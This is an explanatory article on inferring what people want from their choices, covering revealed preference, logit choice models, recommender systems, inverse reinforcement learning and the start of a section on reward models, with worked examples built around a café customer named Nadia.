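# Inferring human preferences from past behaviour, and whether prediction amounts to understanding what people want

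## How could a record of choices show what someone prefers?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they have done. Economists have had a formal theory of it since 1938, and software now applies descendants of that theory to billions of people. A recommender system ranks films, products or posts for a user by predicting how the user will respond to them. A reward model, which AI developers use to train chatbots, scores possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Personal AI agents, which book and buy things on someone's behalf, have to predict what that person would have picked. All of these start from a behavioural record, meaning data on what a person did, such as clicks, purchases, viewing time, ratings or choices between two answers. Inferring preferences from this record requires some theory of how behaviour relates to preference.

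### Choice, preference, reason, belief and welfare

Suppose Nadia orders a green tea instead of a coffee at a café. Her *choice* is the order, the only part of this that appears in the café's sales data. Her *preference* is her ranking of the tea over the coffee, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and sets one option against another. By contrast, a person can desire something without comparing it with anything.

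Nadia's *reason* is what counts for her in favour of the tea, and it explains the order if she acted on it. Her reason is that coffee this late keeps her awake. That leads to green tea only if she also has the *belief* that green tea contains no caffeine. The belief is false, so *what is good for her* (philosophers call this her welfare) may well have been the peppermint tea on the same menu.

Nadia orders a green tea because she wants to sleep that night and doesn't know it contains caffeine. The man behind her orders the same tea because he dislikes coffee. The two orders are identical in the sales data, but the next morning she will have coffee and he will have tea again. If somebody tells Nadia about the caffeine, she will order something else, although she wants to sleep as much as before. People also choose things on impulse that they would rank lower a minute later.

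Preference also differs from welfare because people care about their friends, about justice and about keeping their commitments, and they act on these concerns, sometimes at their own expense. If "preference" covers everything that moves a person to choose, satisfying someone's preferences will not always benefit that person, but if it covers only the person's own benefit, it will leave many choices unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one cannot tie preference strongly to both choice and welfare. In what follows, "preference" is tied to choice and means a ranking that takes into account everything the person cares about.

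### Revealed preference

Nineteenth-century economists thought people bought whatever gave them the most pleasure, and they called the amount of pleasure "utility". Nobody could measure it accurately, and in the early twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists should rely only on how people rank their options. In a 1938 paper in *Economica*, the American economist Paul Samuelson wrote that even theories based on rankings showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He also thought that explaining choices by utility was circular. If the only evidence that tea has more utility for Nadia is that she bought it, then its utility cannot explain why she bought it.

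Samuelson's solution was to start with purchases. Revealed preference is the assumption that a person's choices show what that person prefers, and a consistency condition gives this assumption its content. In the version Hands gives in *The Road to Rationalization*, someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not available. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain that, in shopping data, B was available if it cost no more at that day's prices than what the shopper bought.

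Suppose Nadia spends 8 euros a week on tea and coffee. Basket A holds three packets of tea and one of coffee, and basket B holds one of tea and three of coffee. At the corner shop every packet costs 2 euros, so either basket costs 8 euros, and she buys A. The next week she buys B at a supermarket. Whether the two purchases are consistent depends on the supermarket's prices.

| | Tea, per packet | Coffee, per packet | Cost of A | Cost of B | Nadia buys |
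|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner shop | €2.00 | €2.00 | €8.00 | €8.00 | A |
| Supermarket, if tea is dear | €5.00 | €1.00 | €16.00 | €8.00 | B |
| Supermarket, if tea is cheap | €0.50 | €2.50 | €4.00 | €8.00 | B |

If tea is expensive, she cannot afford basket A, so buying B does not show how she ranks the two, and the condition holds. If tea is cheap, she could have bought A for half the money but chose B, which breaks the condition. No fixed ranking of the two baskets can explain both purchases if she prefers having more to having less. Her tastes may have changed during the week, or she may have had coffee drinkers coming to stay, but the receipts do not show which.

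The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so a shopper can pass it while choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition to exclude such cycles. Sydney Afriat then considered the case researchers actually face, where they have only a finite list of purchases. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand recount, he showed in 1967 that any list passing a slightly relaxed form of Houthakker's test has a utility function that fits every purchase on it. A utility function here is only a set of numbers assigned to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. Samuelson had wanted to do without utility, but the research programme he began led to a method for constructing it from purchase records.

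This kind of utility conveys less than the older kind because only the order of the numbers matters, so 2 and 1 represent the same preference as 200 and 7. The theorem also does not require the shopper to have any such ranking in mind. Whether a preference is a mental state or only a pattern in choices remains in dispute.

### Why the rule has to be probabilistic

People do not always make the same choice twice. With the same menu at the same prices, Nadia may order tea on seven afternoons out of ten and coffee on the other three. Under a strict reading of revealed preference, she is inconsistent, is indifferent, or keeps changing her mind, and the theory makes no use of the seven-to-three ratio. An analyst needs a rule under which people pick the better option more often, and increasingly so as the gap between the options widens.

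The standard one is the logit choice rule. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of that option's utility:

P(A) = exp(u_A) / [exp(u_A) + exp(u_B) + …]

where the sum in the denominator runs over every option on offer. Let tea have a utility of 2 for Nadia and coffee a utility of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, is 0.73. She orders tea 73 percent of the time. Utilities of 12 and 11 would give the same 73 percent, since only the difference counts. With no difference the chance is 50 percent, with a difference of two 88 percent, and with a difference of five above 99. The size of the gap now carries information, which it did not in Afriat's theorem.

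The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule of this kind in 1959, and the economist Daniel McFadden derived it in 1974 from the assumption that people maximise utility. They interpreted it differently. In the psychological reading, choice itself is random, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), which accompanied McFadden's Nobel prize. McFadden treated each person's choice as fully determined, and as random only to an analyst who cannot see everything that determines it.

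McFadden's derivation splits a person's utility for an option into two parts. One is the same for everyone with the same observed characteristics, such as age and income, and the other is peculiar to the individual. The analyst cannot observe the individual part and so treats it as a random draw. The probability that someone picks the bus is then the probability that the bus has a higher total utility for them than every alternative. If the draws are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, this probability reduces to the logit formula.

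So 73 percent can describe one wavering person, or a hundred people who look alike in the data, 73 of whom would always take the tea. The café's forecast of tea sales is the same in both cases, but Nadia wavers in the first and may always take the tea in the second.

The derivation also leaves a scale factor in the formula, which multiplies every utility and shrinks as the unobserved part gets more variable. Choices alone determine only the product of the scale factor and the utilities, so a strong preference with a lot of noise can produce the same record as a weak preference with very little.

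Another weakness of the formula is that the odds between two options never depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose the café adds a second brand of green tea that Nadia likes exactly as much as the old one. The logit rule then lowers her chance of ordering coffee from 27 to 16 percent, though the new brand should not draw her away from coffee on the days when she wants it. Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's model in 1960, and McFadden later developed more general versions in which a new option takes choices mainly from similar ones.

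### Running the rule backwards

With only two options, the logit rule is identical to a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive score p and sets the chance that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Replacing p with exp(u) gives the logit formula. Chess ratings and most reward models use the same mathematics.

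Analysts mostly use the model in reverse, starting with who beat whom, or which answer people liked better, and looking for the scores that make those results most probable. If Nadia chooses tea over coffee 73 times in 100, the gap in utility is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Suppose she also chooses coffee over hot chocolate 73 times in 100. The gap between tea and hot chocolate is then about 2, and the model gives an 88 percent chance that she chooses tea over hot chocolate, even if nobody has seen her choose between those two.

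A single choice can also be informative, depending on what the person turned down. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011) combines the logit rule with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and uses bags of sweets as an example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an ordinary sweet has a utility of 1, a bag is worth the sum of its contents, and there is initially a 50 percent chance that a child loves liquorice, which would give it a utility of 5. The child takes a bag with one piece of liquorice and leaves a bag with four other sweets. A child with no special liking for liquorice would do that about 5 percent of the time and a liquorice lover 73 percent, so the probability that this child loves liquorice rises from 50 to 94 percent. If the child had instead taken a bag of four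 sweets, one of them liquorice, over a bag with a single ordinary sweet, the probability would have risen only to 51 percent, because nearly any child would do the same.

People seem to reason about each other in roughly this way. Jern and colleagues asked 43 undergraduates to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. With two outliers excluded, the students' average ranking differed from the model's by 2.3 places per choice. A simpler account, in which people consider only how surprising a choice is, was off by 7.0 places. The experiment does not test whether the students' judgements were correct, since the person choosing the sweets was imaginary.

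### Predicting more of the same, and predicting something new

We can forecast Nadia's order tomorrow at four, in the same café with the same menu, by counting her past orders, with little need for a theory. It is harder to predict what she will order at eight in the morning, or after the price of tea has doubled, or when the café adds a new drink.

McFadden tested the logit rule on a case of this harder sort. In the early 1970s the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco, was still under construction, so there was no record of anyone choosing to ride it. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers and modelled their choices as responses to the features of each way of travelling, such as the waiting time or the number of blocks to the stop. The planned railway had such features too, so the model could assign it a utility. As McFadden recalled in Access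 Magazine, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. His team predicted 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent.

The predicted total was nearly perfect, but McFadden wrote that the team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how far people were willing to walk to public transport and how many would keep using buses once the trains were running.

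*Statistical extrapolation* means applying a pattern fitted to past choices to cases outside the data, as McFadden did. Philosophers who write about preferences often have in mind what may be called *idealised extrapolation*, which means working out what a person would want if they were better informed or more reflective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Arneson's account of "ideally considered preferences", the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. For Nadia's afternoons, statistical extrapolation predicts another green tea, while idealised extrapolation gives peppermint, because she would want it if she knew about the caffeine.

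Anyone can check the statistical forecast against what Nadia orders tomorrow at four, but they can't check the idealised one this way because nobody ever has all the relevant information. According to the encyclopedia's entry, there is also no easy way to determine a person's ideally considered preferences from their actual ones.

An app that suggests green tea to Nadia every afternoon will be right on most days. Yet it may have no information about her sleep, her mistake about caffeine, or how she differs from the man behind her in the queue. Does a correct prediction of this kind mean that the system understands what the person wants?

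## How do recommender systems predict the next choice from past ones?

An app can predict Nadia's next tea by counting her past orders. Counting does not help with a film she has never watched, because her record contains nothing about it. Most recommender systems start from other people's records, which do include the film.

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's response to an item from the responses of people with similar records. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) contrasts it with content filtering, which, unlike collaborative filtering, needs a description of every item. For the internet radio service Pandora, for instance, trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. A simple version of collaborative filtering finds people who liked the same films as Nadia and recommends whatever else most of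 them liked.

### Matrix factorisation

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released more than 100 million ratings that about 500,000 customers had given to 17,000 films. It offered a million dollars to the first team whose predictions beat its own system's by 10 percent. A table with a row for each customer and a column for each film would have 8.5 billion cells, about 99 percent of them empty, and the teams had to predict the missing ratings.

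Matrix factorisation, the most popular method in the contest, gives each viewer and each film a short list of numbers, or vector. It predicts viewer u's rating of film i as

predicted rating = μ + b_u + b_i + q_i · p_u

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The user bias b_u is how far this viewer's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and the item bias b_i is how far the film's ratings tend to be above or below it. The last term multiplies the film's vector q_i by the viewer's vector p_u, number by number, and adds up the products. Engineers call the positions in these vectors factors, and a typical model has 20 to 100.

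Two factors are enough for an example with invented numbers. Suppose an analyst has labelled them "serious versus light" and "action versus talk". The average rating is 3.6 stars. A war drama has an item bias of +0.4 and the vector (1.0, 0.5), so it is serious and has some action. A slapstick comedy has a bias of −0.3 and the vector (−1.0, 0.5).

| Viewer | User bias | User vector | War drama | Slapstick comedy |
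|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | −0.2 | (0.8, −0.4) | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Omar | +0.3 | (−0.9, 0.6) | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Lena | 0.0 | (0.1, −0.2) | 4.0 | 3.1 |

For Nadia and the war drama, the product of the vectors is 0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.4) × 0.5 = 0.6, so the model predicts 3.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 4.4 stars. For Lena, the product is zero. Her predicted rating of 4.0 is the average plus the drama's general popularity, and the model would predict the same for anyone without strong tastes or a habit of rating high or low.

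Nobody enters these numbers by hand. The software starts with arbitrary ones and changes them to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (r_ui − μ − b_u − b_i − q_i · p_u)² + λ (‖p_u‖² + ‖q_i‖² + b_u² + b_i²)

The sum runs over all known ratings r_ui. Its first part is the squared error of each prediction, and its second part penalises large numbers, with λ setting how heavily. Without this penalty, the model could use an extreme vector to reproduce a viewer's three ratings perfectly, and then make absurd predictions about every other film.

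One common procedure goes through the ratings one at a time. If Nadia gives the war drama five stars, 0.6 more than predicted, the procedure moves her vector a little towards the film's and the film's a little towards hers. With a step size of 0.1 and λ at 0.02, Nadia's vector goes from (0.80, −0.40) to (0.86, −0.37). After many passes over millions of ratings, films that the same people like end up with similar vectors, even though the calculation doesn't use the words "serious" and "action".

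Netflix's own system had a root-mean-square error of 0.95 stars, an average that gives large misses more weight. Winning the prize required cutting that by 10 percent, to 0.86. By 2008 Koren and colleagues, together with another team, had come within a fraction of a percentage point of that target by combining more than 100 sets of predictions. The typical error was still not much under a star on a scale of one to five. Koren and colleagues also note that the biases capture much of the variation in ratings, so a good part of the accuracy comes from how generous a viewer is and how popular a film is.

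### Records without ratings

Most people rate few things, but they leave records of what they watched, clicked and bought, which engineers call implicit feedback. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) used data from a digital television service that had no ratings. If the set was tuned to a programme, someone in the household probably liked it, though the viewer may have been asleep. A household that didn't tune in may have disliked the programme, never heard of it, or been out that evening.

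Hu and colleagues turned each observation into a guess and a degree of confidence in the guess. The guess p is 1 if the household watched the programme and 0 if it did not. The confidence c rises with the amount of viewing. In one version c = 1 + 40r, where r is the number of times the household watched the programme in full. An unwatched programme gets a confidence of 1, one watched 70 percent of the way through gets 29, and one watched twice gets 81. The model then looks for household vectors x and programme vectors y that minimise

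Σ c (p − x · y)² + λ (‖x‖² + ‖y‖²)

over every combination of household and programme, including all the unwatched ones. An error about a programme watched twice costs 81 times as much as an equal error about an unwatched one, so silence counts as evidence of dislike, but very weak evidence. Repeated viewing raises the confidence and leaves the guess at 1. People may watch a film they love once and a series they quite like every week, so the number of viewings is a poor measure of how much they like something.

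The team trained the model on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes and tested it on the following week, leaving out programmes that a household had already watched. For each household, the model ranked all the programmes from 0 percent at the top of the list to 100 percent at the bottom. The programmes people went on to watch would average 50 percent in a random list. They averaged 16.5 percent in a list ranked by popularity and 8.4 percent with the factor model. Personalising the list roughly halved the average, but most of the improvement over chance came from the popularity ranking, which was the same for every household.

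Households that watched a lot of television were no easier to predict than most others. Hu and colleagues suggest this is probably because several people were using the same set. In that case, the vector x describes a mixture of their tastes, which may not match those of any one person in the house.

### Treating a history as a sentence

Basic matrix factorisation ignores the order of events, so it cannot use the fact that someone who finished the first episode of a series last night will probably want the second one tonight. Sequence models account for order by treating a person's history as a language model treats a sentence, with events in place of words, and learning to predict the next event. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2027) describes how early versions compressed a session into a single representation with recurrent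 networks, which process one event after another. A later model, SASRec, used self-attention, which weights each past event by its relevance to the prediction.

*Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a large sequence model at Netflix. The model takes each event in a viewer's history as one token, which combines what the viewer did, the circumstances and information about the title. It then computes a vector for the viewer and multiplies it by each candidate title's vector to get a score, much as in matrix factorisation. The logit choice rule turns these learned scores into probabilities, using them in place of utilities. Training adjusts the model to make the title the viewer watched next more probable.

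Order usually matters less in a viewing history than in a sentence, since a viewer who plans to see two films over the weekend may watch either one first. Large services also often compute recommendations in advance, so the viewer may have finished the predicted title before the recommendation appears. Xu and colleagues therefore trained their model to predict several upcoming titles at once, with a weight that halves for every hour a title lies in the future.

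### Item codes built from content

A sequence model needs a way to identify each item. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026) explains that for most of the past two decades, companies used arbitrary numbers such as "movie 4200". Such a number carries no information about the film, so whatever the model learns from it has to come from people who have watched the film. On the day of release nobody has watched it, a difficulty that engineers call the cold-start problem.

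A semantic ID replaces an item's number with a short series of codes computed from its content, such as text, images or sound. One common method converts the content into a vector and finds the nearest entry in a fixed list of reference vectors. The position of that entry in the list is the first code. The software then subtracts the reference vector from the item's vector, matches the remainder against a second list to get the second code, and so on. Two courtroom dramas might share their first two codes, as in 12-5-40 and 12-5-7.

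The recommender can then generate its prediction one code at a time. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?*, give the probability of an item as a product:

P(item | history) = P(code 1 | history) × P(code 2 | history, code 1) × P(code 3 | history, codes 1 and 2) …

Suppose a recommender identifies a film by the code 12-5-40 and predicts each number in turn from Nadia's viewing history. If it gives 12 a probability of 0.2, 5 a probability of 0.5 after 12, and 40 a probability of 0.3 after 12-5, the probability of the film is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03. Watching films whose codes begin with 12-5 raises the probability of a new film whose code begins the same way, even if nobody has watched it yet.

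Li and colleagues report that Google, Kuaishou and Meta use semantic IDs in their ranking systems. But researchers have not agreed on how to make these IDs. When Chen and colleagues compared the main designs on data about video games, short videos and local businesses, no design was best on all the data, and longer IDs or a larger model sometimes made the recommendations worse.

### Adding up several predicted actions

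A social network has to predict many possible responses to each post and combine those predictions to rank the posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the code that the social network X published in 2025. When a user opened the main feed, the system collected about 1,700 posts, predicted how the user would engage with each one, and ranked them. The published code did not include the weights that X gave to different kinds of engagement.

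The documentation that X (2026) published with newer code in May lists 15 actions, including liking, replying, clicking, following the author, muting and reporting. The user's history of engagement goes into the model together with the candidate posts, and a probability for each action comes out. The score is then

score = Σ weight × P(action)

with negative weights for actions such as blocking or reporting. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) lists similar predictions, among them how long someone will look at a post and whether they will share it, take a screenshot or click "Show more". Some platforms also include predicted answers to user surveys.

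X later released code that contains its weights. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Suppose Nadia has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. She has a 5 percent chance of liking a post about parking rules and a 4 percent chance of replying to it. Her chance of reporting each post is 0.01 percent. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives the photo a score of 0.100 + 0.050 − 0.023 = 0.127 and the parking post a score of 0.025 + 0.200 − 0.023 = 0.202. The parking post ranks first, although she is four times as likely to like the photo. If her chance of reporting the parking post rose to 0.05 percent, its score would drop to about 0.108 and the photo would rank first.

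The model learns the probabilities from users' behaviour, while X sets the weights. The blog post notes that the weights partly compensate for how rare an action is, which is why the weight on reports is so large. The score ranks options as a utility function does, but it depends on X's weights, and nothing in Nadia's record implies that a reply should count ten times as much as a like.

X's model also scores each post independently of the others on offer, which keeps the scores consistent and lets X store them for reuse. This brings back a weakness of the logit rule, which doesn't account for how similar two options are. Five posts by one author could all rank near the top, although Nadia may not want another after reading the first. X corrects for this afterwards by reducing an author's second post to 62.5 percent of its score and the third to about 44 percent.

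### How predictable is viewing?

Xu and colleagues tested how much prediction improves as the model grows by training versions whose main part had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A training cycle uses about 2 trillion behaviour tokens, comparable to the amount of text used to train a large language model.

They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank. A model scores 1 if the title that the viewer went on to watch was first in its list, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on, and the researchers average these scores over many cases. They then fitted a curve to the results:

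P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)^(−a)

N is the number of parameters, and N₀ and a determine how quickly accuracy improves. As N grows, the subtracted term shrinks towards zero, so accuracy approaches the ceiling P₀. The researchers fitted a separate ceiling for each of three kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Fitted ceiling | Accuracy lost when predictions are 48 hours old | Gain of the large model over the small one in a one-week test |
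|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run taste | 0.311 | 4% at most | 22.5% |
| Short-run engagement | 0.604 | 41% | 11.3% |
| Driven by timing and availability | 1.075 | 18% | 7.4% |

A mean reciprocal rank cannot exceed 1, so the 1.075 reflects estimation error and is effectively about 1. The best model was already close to the ceiling for short-run engagement but had room to improve on long-run taste.

The figures in the last column come from a test on 1 million users. The new model ran in the background of Netflix's service for a week without showing users its recommendations, and the researchers compared its output with what people watched. The large model did better than the small one on all three kinds of behaviour. The two models also differed in their training target and in how they handled new titles, so the improvement cannot be attributed to size alone.

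A score of 0.311 is slightly worse than a model would get by always ranking the right title third, which would be impressive in a large catalogue. It does not mean that 31 percent of taste is predictable. The limit on accuracy also depends on the data and the training target. When Xu and colleagues trained the model to predict five upcoming titles instead of one, accuracy on long-run taste rose by 19.6 percent with fresh predictions. Information that Netflix lacks, such as who else is watching, might raise the limit further.

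A model can also score low even when a viewer's taste is clear. If ten films would suit Nadia equally well tonight, she will watch only one, and the model loses points for ranking any of the other nine above it. Her choice also depends on which titles Netflix shows her.

The near-perfect ceiling for timing and availability is weaker evidence about individuals than it looks. Xu and colleagues describe this behaviour as depending on launches, the catalogue and demand across the whole population. When a popular series returns, a model can predict that Nadia will watch it that evening because many people will. Predicting the behaviour with the highest ceiling therefore requires the least information about her. Long-run taste, which is closest to what people usually mean by someone's preferences, has the lowest ceiling, though its predictions stay accurate longest.

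### Prediction from repetition alone

In *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past*, Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) forecast choices using only one assumption, that people are more likely to choose whatever they have chosen more often before. They adapted this idea from a model of ants choosing between two paths to food, in which each ant leaves a chemical trail that makes its path more attractive to the ants behind it.

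Their model covers two options. Let r be the share of a person's past choices that went to the first option. The chance that this person chooses it next is h(r), where h can be any function that never falls as r rises. To estimate h, the researchers group observations by r and calculate how often people in each group chose the first option next. If a group with a higher r chose it less often than a group with a lower r, they average the rates of neighbouring groups until the estimates never fall as r rises.

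The researchers tried this on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and counted each film a user rated as a choice of genre. One comparison, between comedy and romance, covered 76,094 users. They fitted h to each user's 11th to 15th films and tested it on the 16th to 20th.

| Past share of comedies | Forecast chance that the next film is a comedy | Smoothed frequency in the test data |
|---|---|---|
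| 16% | 24% | 21% |
| 33% | 47% | 47% |
| 49% | 58% | 60% |
| 67% | 69% | 70% |
| 83% | 77% | 77% |

The forecasts are very close, given that genre is the only information they use about the films. Giving more weight to highly rated films did not improve them. But forecasts that are accurate across thousands of people can still be quite uncertain for any one of them. Among users with a past share of 49 percent, a forecast of 58 percent is about right for the group, but it predicts a single user's choice only slightly better than a coin toss. The model also gives everyone with the same share the same forecast and assumes that tastes do not change. Sadhukhan and colleagues leave changing preferences and personal characteristics to later work.

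Someone may watch comedies because they cheer her up, because her partner picks them, or because the service keeps putting them at the top of the screen. The function h and its forecast are the same in each case.

### Whether a factor is a reason

A factor such as "serious versus light" seems to explain more than a count does, because Nadia might mention something like it if a friend asked why she liked a film. Koren and colleagues found similar factors in the Netflix ratings. The strongest ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious stories with strong female leads, and the next from mainstream formula to quirky independent films. Other factors can be impossible to interpret, and even the clear ones group some films oddly. The first two placed *Annie Hall* next to *Citizen Kane*, and it took a third to separate them.

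Seriousness can be Nadia's reason for rating a film highly only if it counts in the film's favour for her. Her score of 0.8 shows only that she gives high ratings to films that people with similar records also rate highly. She may love serious films, or she may teach history and rate war dramas by how useful they are in class. Her ratings, and therefore her vector, could be identical in both cases.

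There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. A predicted rating depends on the two vectors only through their product, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every product unchanged. If we rotate the example by 45 degrees, Nadia's vector becomes (0.85, 0.28) and the war drama's becomes (0.35, 1.06), but their product is still 0.6. The penalty in the training sum also stays the same, because rotation does not change a vector's length. Yet each new axis is a blend of seriousness and action with no name in English. Analysts usually choose the axes that account for the most variation in the ratings, which is a sensible convention, but the ratings fit Nadia's "seriousness" and the unnamed blend equally well. If seriousness is what draws her, the factor is a useful sign of her reason, but the model would predict just as accurately if something else drew her.

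Some recommenders also produce explanations. Hu and colleagues found a way to split a recommendation into contributions from programmes the household had already watched. For one household, the model recommended the dance contest *So You Think You Can Dance* largely because the household had watched *Hell's Kitchen*, *Judge Judy* and similar shows, with the top five contributing 36 percent of the score. This correctly explains how the software arrived at the recommendation, but not what anyone in the household enjoys about these programmes.

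Newer systems write a description of the user's interests before predicting the next item. Zhu and colleagues have a language model draft several descriptions for each purchase history. They keep the best one only if it raises the predicted probability of the item the person bought next, then train the recommender on the descriptions they kept. On Amazon video game data, the full method, which adds a further round of training, put the correct item in its top five suggestions 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for the best competing method. A description that attributes a purchase to a nephew's birthday could be kept even if the person has no nephew, because descriptions are selected for improving prediction and not checked for truth.

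## How do other systems turn choices into a model of a person's goals?

Most mornings Nadia cycles to work and turns left at the end of her street. A program could predict another left turn tomorrow by copying this habit, a method the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls behaviour cloning. The program could instead work out what she would have to care about for her route to make sense, and predict her next turn from that. Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and looks for the behaviour that produces the most total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it.

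### From a route to a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the problem in terms of states, actions and a policy. In Nadia's case, a state is the junction she has reached, an action is the road she takes next, and her policy is which road she takes at each junction. Their method searches for a reward function under which, at every junction, her road leads to at least as much total reward as any other. The method uses total reward because a dull street may lead to a pleasant park.

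Too many reward functions meet this condition. If every road is worth zero, all routes tie and anything Nadia does is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The condition also assumes that she plans perfectly, so if she turns left on Monday and right on Tuesday, the two turns must be equally good.

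Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped this assumption by applying the logit choice rule to whole routes:

P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Σ exp(R(any route))

R is the route's total reward, a weighted sum of features such as minutes of riding or number of turns. Suppose that Nadia's weights are −0.2 for a minute on quiet streets and −0.5 for a minute on a main road, and that she has three ways to get to work.

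| Route | First turn | Quiet minutes | Main-road minutes | Total reward | Chance | Chance if the footbridge closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Left | 10 | 0 | −2.0 | 82% | – |
| Ring road | Left | 5 | 10 | −6.0 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Park | Right | 18 | 0 | −3.6 | 16.5% | 92% |

To find the weights from her rides, the software starts with a guess and calculates how she would ride if it were right. If both kinds of road had a weight of −0.2, she would take the ring road on 23 percent of mornings and average 2.3 minutes a day on main roads. Her record shows an average of 0.15 minutes, so the software lowers the weight for main roads and tries again. It stops when the predicted average for every feature equals the one in her record. Many sets of probabilities would produce those averages. The formula gives the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probability over the routes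 as evenly as the averages allow.

Similar routes cause the same problem as the second brand of green tea at the café. If the council splits the park route into two parallel paths, the formula counts them as separate options and raises Nadia's predicted chance of going through the park from 16.5 to 28 percent.

### When a road closes

If the footbridge closes for repairs, a program that has copied Nadia's turns still predicts a left turn at the end of her street, because nothing at that junction has changed. A program that has learned her reward function recalculates the routes. Turning left now leads only to the ring road, so its predicted chance of a left turn falls from 83.5 to 8 percent. If the council then opens a new path that takes 12 quiet minutes, the program predicts that she will use it 75 percent of the time, before anyone has ridden on it. McFadden's team could forecast travel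 on a railway still under construction for the same reason.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compared the two approaches on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. The researchers estimated how strongly drivers preferred or avoided each kind of road and turn, allowing for the time of day, accidents and congestion, and tested the predictions on trips they had held back. This preference model predicted 93.2 percent of turns correctly, against 86.2 percent for the best model of past turns. Given only the start and end of a trip, it predicted routes that matched 82.6 percent of the distance driven, compared with 72.5 percent for assuming the fastest route and 62.5 percent for a model that copied drivers' habits.

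The habit models had too few examples. One made predictions from what drivers had done at the same intersection on the way to the same area. Defining the destination more precisely cut its accuracy from 85.8 to 59.3 percent because fewer past trips matched.

Ziebart and colleagues say their method models "the reasons for actions rather than the actions themselves". The learned costs are closer to reasons than a count of turns is, because they concern things a driver could care about and apply to streets the driver has never used. But a high cost for motorways at rush hour could reflect a dislike of stress, of wasting fuel or of arriving late, and the researchers note that the model has no explicit understanding that one route is more stressful than another. The model also uses one set of costs for all 25 drivers. When the team asked 21 students how they would drive between two familiar places,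 no route got more than eight votes, so shared costs probably describe many individuals badly.

Learned rewards do not always transfer to new environments, either. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) gave several methods 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert in small artificial environments, then tested them in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the largest shortfall from the best achievable result, multiplied by 100. The training environments differed from each other to a similar degree in the first column of results, but some were much more unusual than others in the second.

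| Method | Training environments | Shortfall, evenly varied | Shortfall, unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Learning a reward | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying designed to cope with variation | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Learning a reward, taking environments in turn | Several | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learning a reward, choosing the most informative environment | Several | 2.9 | 12.6 |

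With a single training environment, learning a reward was worse than copying. If Nadia's only quiet route runs along a canal, we can't tell from her rides whether she likes quiet or water, and the two preferences would lead her to different routes in another town. Seeing her in several towns could distinguish these preferences. Copying also improved greatly in the evenly varied case, so much of the improvement there comes from the variety of environments.

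In another test, the software often chose to watch the expert in mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the other squares. The researchers could interpret its behaviour this precisely because they had programmed it to follow a known choice rule, but nobody knows the corresponding rule for a person.

### Learning to score answers

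Nobody has a formula for a good chatbot answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect many such comparisons and train a reward model on them. The usual design, which Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, describe, takes a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text and adds a component that outputs a single score. For each pair of answers to the same question, training reduces this loss:

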